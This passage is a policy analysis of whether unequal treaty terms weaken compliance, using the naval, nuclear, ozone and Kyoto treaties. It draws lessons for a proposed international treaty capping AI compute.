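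Tannenwald argues that fairness matters even when national survival is at stake, because most countries increasingly accept that no state can achieve nuclear security alone and that each must consider what the others need for their own security. If so, the nuclear powers need the cooperation of states they have annoyed. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

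These states thought the bargain was unfair, and they responded by refusing new obligations and demanding changes rather than building bombs. A similar response could do more damage to an AI treaty, because the parties would have to keep agreeing to lower the compute cap.

Compliance with the NPT also has other explanations. Nuclear weapons are expensive, building them risks sanctions, and Germany, Japan and South Korea have American protection. Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, adds in New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots* that military power is very unevenly distributed anyway, and that new weapons have often spread gradually despite attempts to control them. A non-nuclear state may resent its position without thinking it would be better off if the treaty collapsed.

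### Delay and money in the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their cuts for ten years. China and India, which expected to make many more refrigerators, stayed out at first. They argued that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and should pay for the substitutes.

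In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund, financed by rich countries, to cover the additional cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations has joined since. Of the four treaties, this one provides the best evidence that compensation changed a state's decision, because China and India had both said what they wanted and joined soon after getting it.

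According to *Justice in Negotiation*, states accept an unequal division if the side that gains from it gives something in return, possibly at another time. The paper interprets the ozone payments as a trade for future development or for past mistreatment, and argues that negotiations stall if the parties don't recognise any such exchange.

Countries that join a treaty do not always comply with it. Russia and several of its neighbours missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, mainly because their economies had collapsed. Foreign money helped them comply later, as the Chayeses would recommend, but Russia also faced the threat of trade restrictions, as Downs and his colleagues would prefer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and they later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again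 after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. China had received a great deal of money from the fund, but the factory owners who cheated did so to make insulating foam more cheaply, regardless of whether their government was satisfied with the treaty.

The ozone treaty was also easier to comply with than an AI treaty would be, because companies had found affordable substitutes for most uses of CFCs. No known alternative to training more capable models would give a country the same military and commercial advantages.

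### The Kyoto exemption

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol's unequal terms favoured poorer states, and some rich ones complained. Rich countries promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, while developing countries had no limits. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001 because it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy. The Senate had made both objections in the Byrd–Hagel resolution before the treaty existed, so they weren't just excuses invented afterwards. But the resolution doesn't show which objection mattered more.

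Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, knowing China had no emissions limit under it and the United States had refused to take part. Canada promised to cut its emissions by 6% but ended up roughly a quarter above its target. In December 2011 its environment minister announced that Canada would withdraw, and said staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars in emissions credits. He also complained that the treaty did not cover the United States or China.

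The exemption for China was the same in 2011 as in 2002, so it can't by itself explain why Canada changed its mind. The EU accepted the same exemption and met its own target. By 2011, Canada had a large bill to pay, an expanding oil industry and a Conservative government that had never liked the treaty, and it could leave without a penalty. The complaint about unequal burdens may have made the withdrawal easier to defend, but Canada had already missed its target by then.

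All 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol with binding targets for 2008–2012 complied, nine of them by using credits. This record supports the Chayeses' view less than it appears to. Compliance was perfect partly because the countries that would have found it hardest were absent, since the United States never joined and Canada withdrew. Russia and Ukraine met their targets easily because their industries had shrunk after 1990, and the 2008 recession reduced emissions elsewhere.

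### Justice in twenty arms negotiations

In *Bargaining over Weapons* (2014), Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman studied ten bilateral and ten multilateral arms control negotiations to find out whether negotiators who follow principles of justice reach more effective agreements.

Coders scored each negotiation on two kinds of justice. Procedural justice covered fair representation, fair treatment, freedom from coercion, and openness. Distributive justice covered equality, proportionality, need, and compensation. They scored how far the distributive principles influenced the talks and did not judge whether the final terms were just. A negotiation counted as effective if it settled many issues, won wide agreement, finished quickly, and produced a comprehensive agreement with gains for all sides.

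| | Bilateral talks | Multilateral talks |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice | Strongly linked to effectiveness | No general benefit; fewer issues settled |
| Distributive justice | More agreements that divided gains, fewer that created joint gains | More substantial agreements |

Half of the bilateral cases accounted for most of the link with procedural justice. In *PIN•Points*, Albin suggests that fair procedures may have failed to help in multilateral talks because they gave more influence to states that wanted the talks to fail. Including too many states may also overload a negotiation.

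These findings support each side treating the other fairly in talks between the United States and China on AI. China would be more likely to cooperate if it could propose its own text and had time to study the American one. The findings give less support to inviting every state from the start, although states with no say would have a justified complaint about a treaty that binds them.

With only ten cases, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the analysis could easily miss moderate effects. Causation could also run the other way, since negotiators who are close to a deal may find it easier to treat each other well.

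The results also differ between fields. Albin and Druckman, in *Procedures matter*, studied 22 trade negotiations and found that fair procedures helped in both bilateral and multilateral talks, while distributive principles mattered only where the procedures were just. In environmental talks, fair procedures helped in multilateral cases but not in bilateral ones, the reverse of the pattern in arms control. Testing two kinds of justice in bilateral and multilateral talks across three fields requires twelve comparisons. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one apparently significant result. Some of the links are too strong to dismiss as chance, but the study gives little reason to expect the arms control pattern to hold for AI.

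A more basic limitation is that Albin and Druckman measured how well negotiations went. Their work provides almost no evidence about whether states keep a treaty, since a state can break an agreement that its diplomats reached quickly and politely.

### What the record can show about cause

Four treaties can rule out some simple claims, but they can't show how often unfairness causes non-compliance. They differ in subject, period, membership and enforcement, and historians remember them partly because something dramatic happened.

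An unequal share alone does not make a state leave a treaty. Japan left the naval treaty, while France and Italy, with smaller shares, gave no notice of withdrawal. Canada left the climate treaty, while the EU stayed. An equal rule does not guarantee compliance either. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons for every party but had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

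The records give some support to a weaker claim, that a sense of unfairness makes a treaty more fragile when something else goes wrong. When militarists gained power in Japan, opponents of the naval treaty already had a popular complaint. The claim is plausible, but a determined government can nearly always find a complaint. Testing the claim properly would require many treaties in which states had similar burdens and temptations but different views of whether their share was fair.

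Psychological experiments can't settle whether uneven burdens weaken a treaty's legitimacy or compliance with it. People in the laboratory often reject an unfair offer even when refusing loses them money, but Albin cautions against assuming that such findings apply to negotiations between states. A finance ministry may accept an unfair deal that serves its country's interests where an individual would take offence and refuse, although a leader with angry voters may not be free to accept it. Albin also notes that ideas about justice can lead to war as well as peace.

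### Inequality that states accept

The four treaties compensated the complaining states differently, and the inequality was not always meant to last.

| Treaty | Who complained | What they received | When the inequality would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Japan | Limits on American and British bases | No date for changing the ratio |
| NPT | States without nuclear weapons | Civilian technology; a promise of disarmament talks | No date |
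| Montreal Protocol | Developing countries | Extra time; money | Ten years after the rich countries' deadlines |
| Kyoto Protocol | United States, Canada | Cheap credits from projects in exempt countries | Left to later talks |

Compensation seems to work best when the recipient can verify that it has been delivered. The ozone fund paid for particular factories to switch chemicals. The NPT's promise of disarmament specified no date or number of warheads, so nuclear and non-nuclear states still disagree about whether the nuclear powers are keeping it. An AI treaty that promised to "share the benefits" of AI would invite the same dispute, whereas a promise of a fixed sum each year would make a breach obvious.

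A time limit can also help, if the parties believe it will hold. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries could plan for the end of their ten-year delay, and rich countries knew the exemption would not last. But at Kyoto, nobody could say when China would accept a limit. If an AI treaty gave China easier terms, an American president could defend them more easily if they had an end date than if the treaty only promised future talks.

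Consent probably matters as well, but it's easy to overrate. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men in 1919, and the victors gave Germany almost no chance to negotiate. German governments evaded the limits from the early 1920s, partly by training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. But in 1935 Hitler freely agreed to limit the German navy to 35% of Britain's, and renounced the agreement four years later because his aims had never been compatible with the limit.

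A later government may also give little weight to its predecessor's consent. Katō accepted the naval ratio as a bargain, but younger officers saw it as something foreigners had imposed on Japan. Similarly, a Brazilian government might join an AI treaty to keep its access to chips, and its successor could call that condition blackmail. MIRI's draft carries much of this risk.

### How AI could change the effect of resentment

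Because AI develops quickly, states that resented their burdens would have more chances to disrupt a treaty. Naval limits could stand for years because battleships took years to build and stayed in service for decades. Under an AI treaty, a state that disliked its share could object every time the cap had to be lowered. The other parties would also have less time to respond to a withdrawal. Japan gave two years' notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, whereas a state with enough chips could train a model above the cap within a month. However, a treaty that lasted only five years might end before resentment had much effect.

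A government that resents the treaty could stay in it and cheat in secret, or ignore cheating by companies. Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 by sampling the air, but a training run can't be detected that way. Inspectors would have to rely on chip registers, power use and whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks the treaty humiliates her country seems less likely to report a secret project than one who thinks it fair, so a sense of unfairness could also weaken inspections.

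The two-country game in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* can show how resentment might increase the need for inspection. In that game, a country complies if the chance of timely discovery is at least about 32%. If resentment lowers the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.5 − *r*, the required chance rises to (0.7 + *r*)/2.2.

| Loss from resentment (*r*) | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
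| 0.3 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 59% |

The values of *r* are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But if inspectors had a 90% chance of discovering a secret programme in time, the country would cheat only if resentment destroyed about half the value of complying. Fair terms therefore matter most where inspection is weak, as it probably would be at the start of an AI treaty signed in the next few years.

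Because superintelligence might give its developer a decisive lead, a single secret project that produced it could defeat the treaty's purpose. This makes each violation more dangerous, and it would be reckless to follow the Chayeses' advice to tolerate a modest amount of non-compliance.

However, when the stakes are this high, resentment also has less effect on whether governments comply. A government convinced that the winner of the AI race takes everything would be tempted to cheat even on fair terms, while one convinced that superintelligence would kill its own citizens would have good reason to comply even with unfair terms. Resentment is most likely to change the decision of a government that expects to gain a little from the treaty and is unsure how great the danger is.

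The effect of resentment on compliance also depends on which state is resentful. China could break the cap with chips it already has, and Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could undermine the controls on chip supply by enforcing them less carefully. Malawi could do neither, so the other parties could treat it unfairly for decades without any effect on compliance. A perfect compliance record would therefore not prove that the treaty was legitimate.
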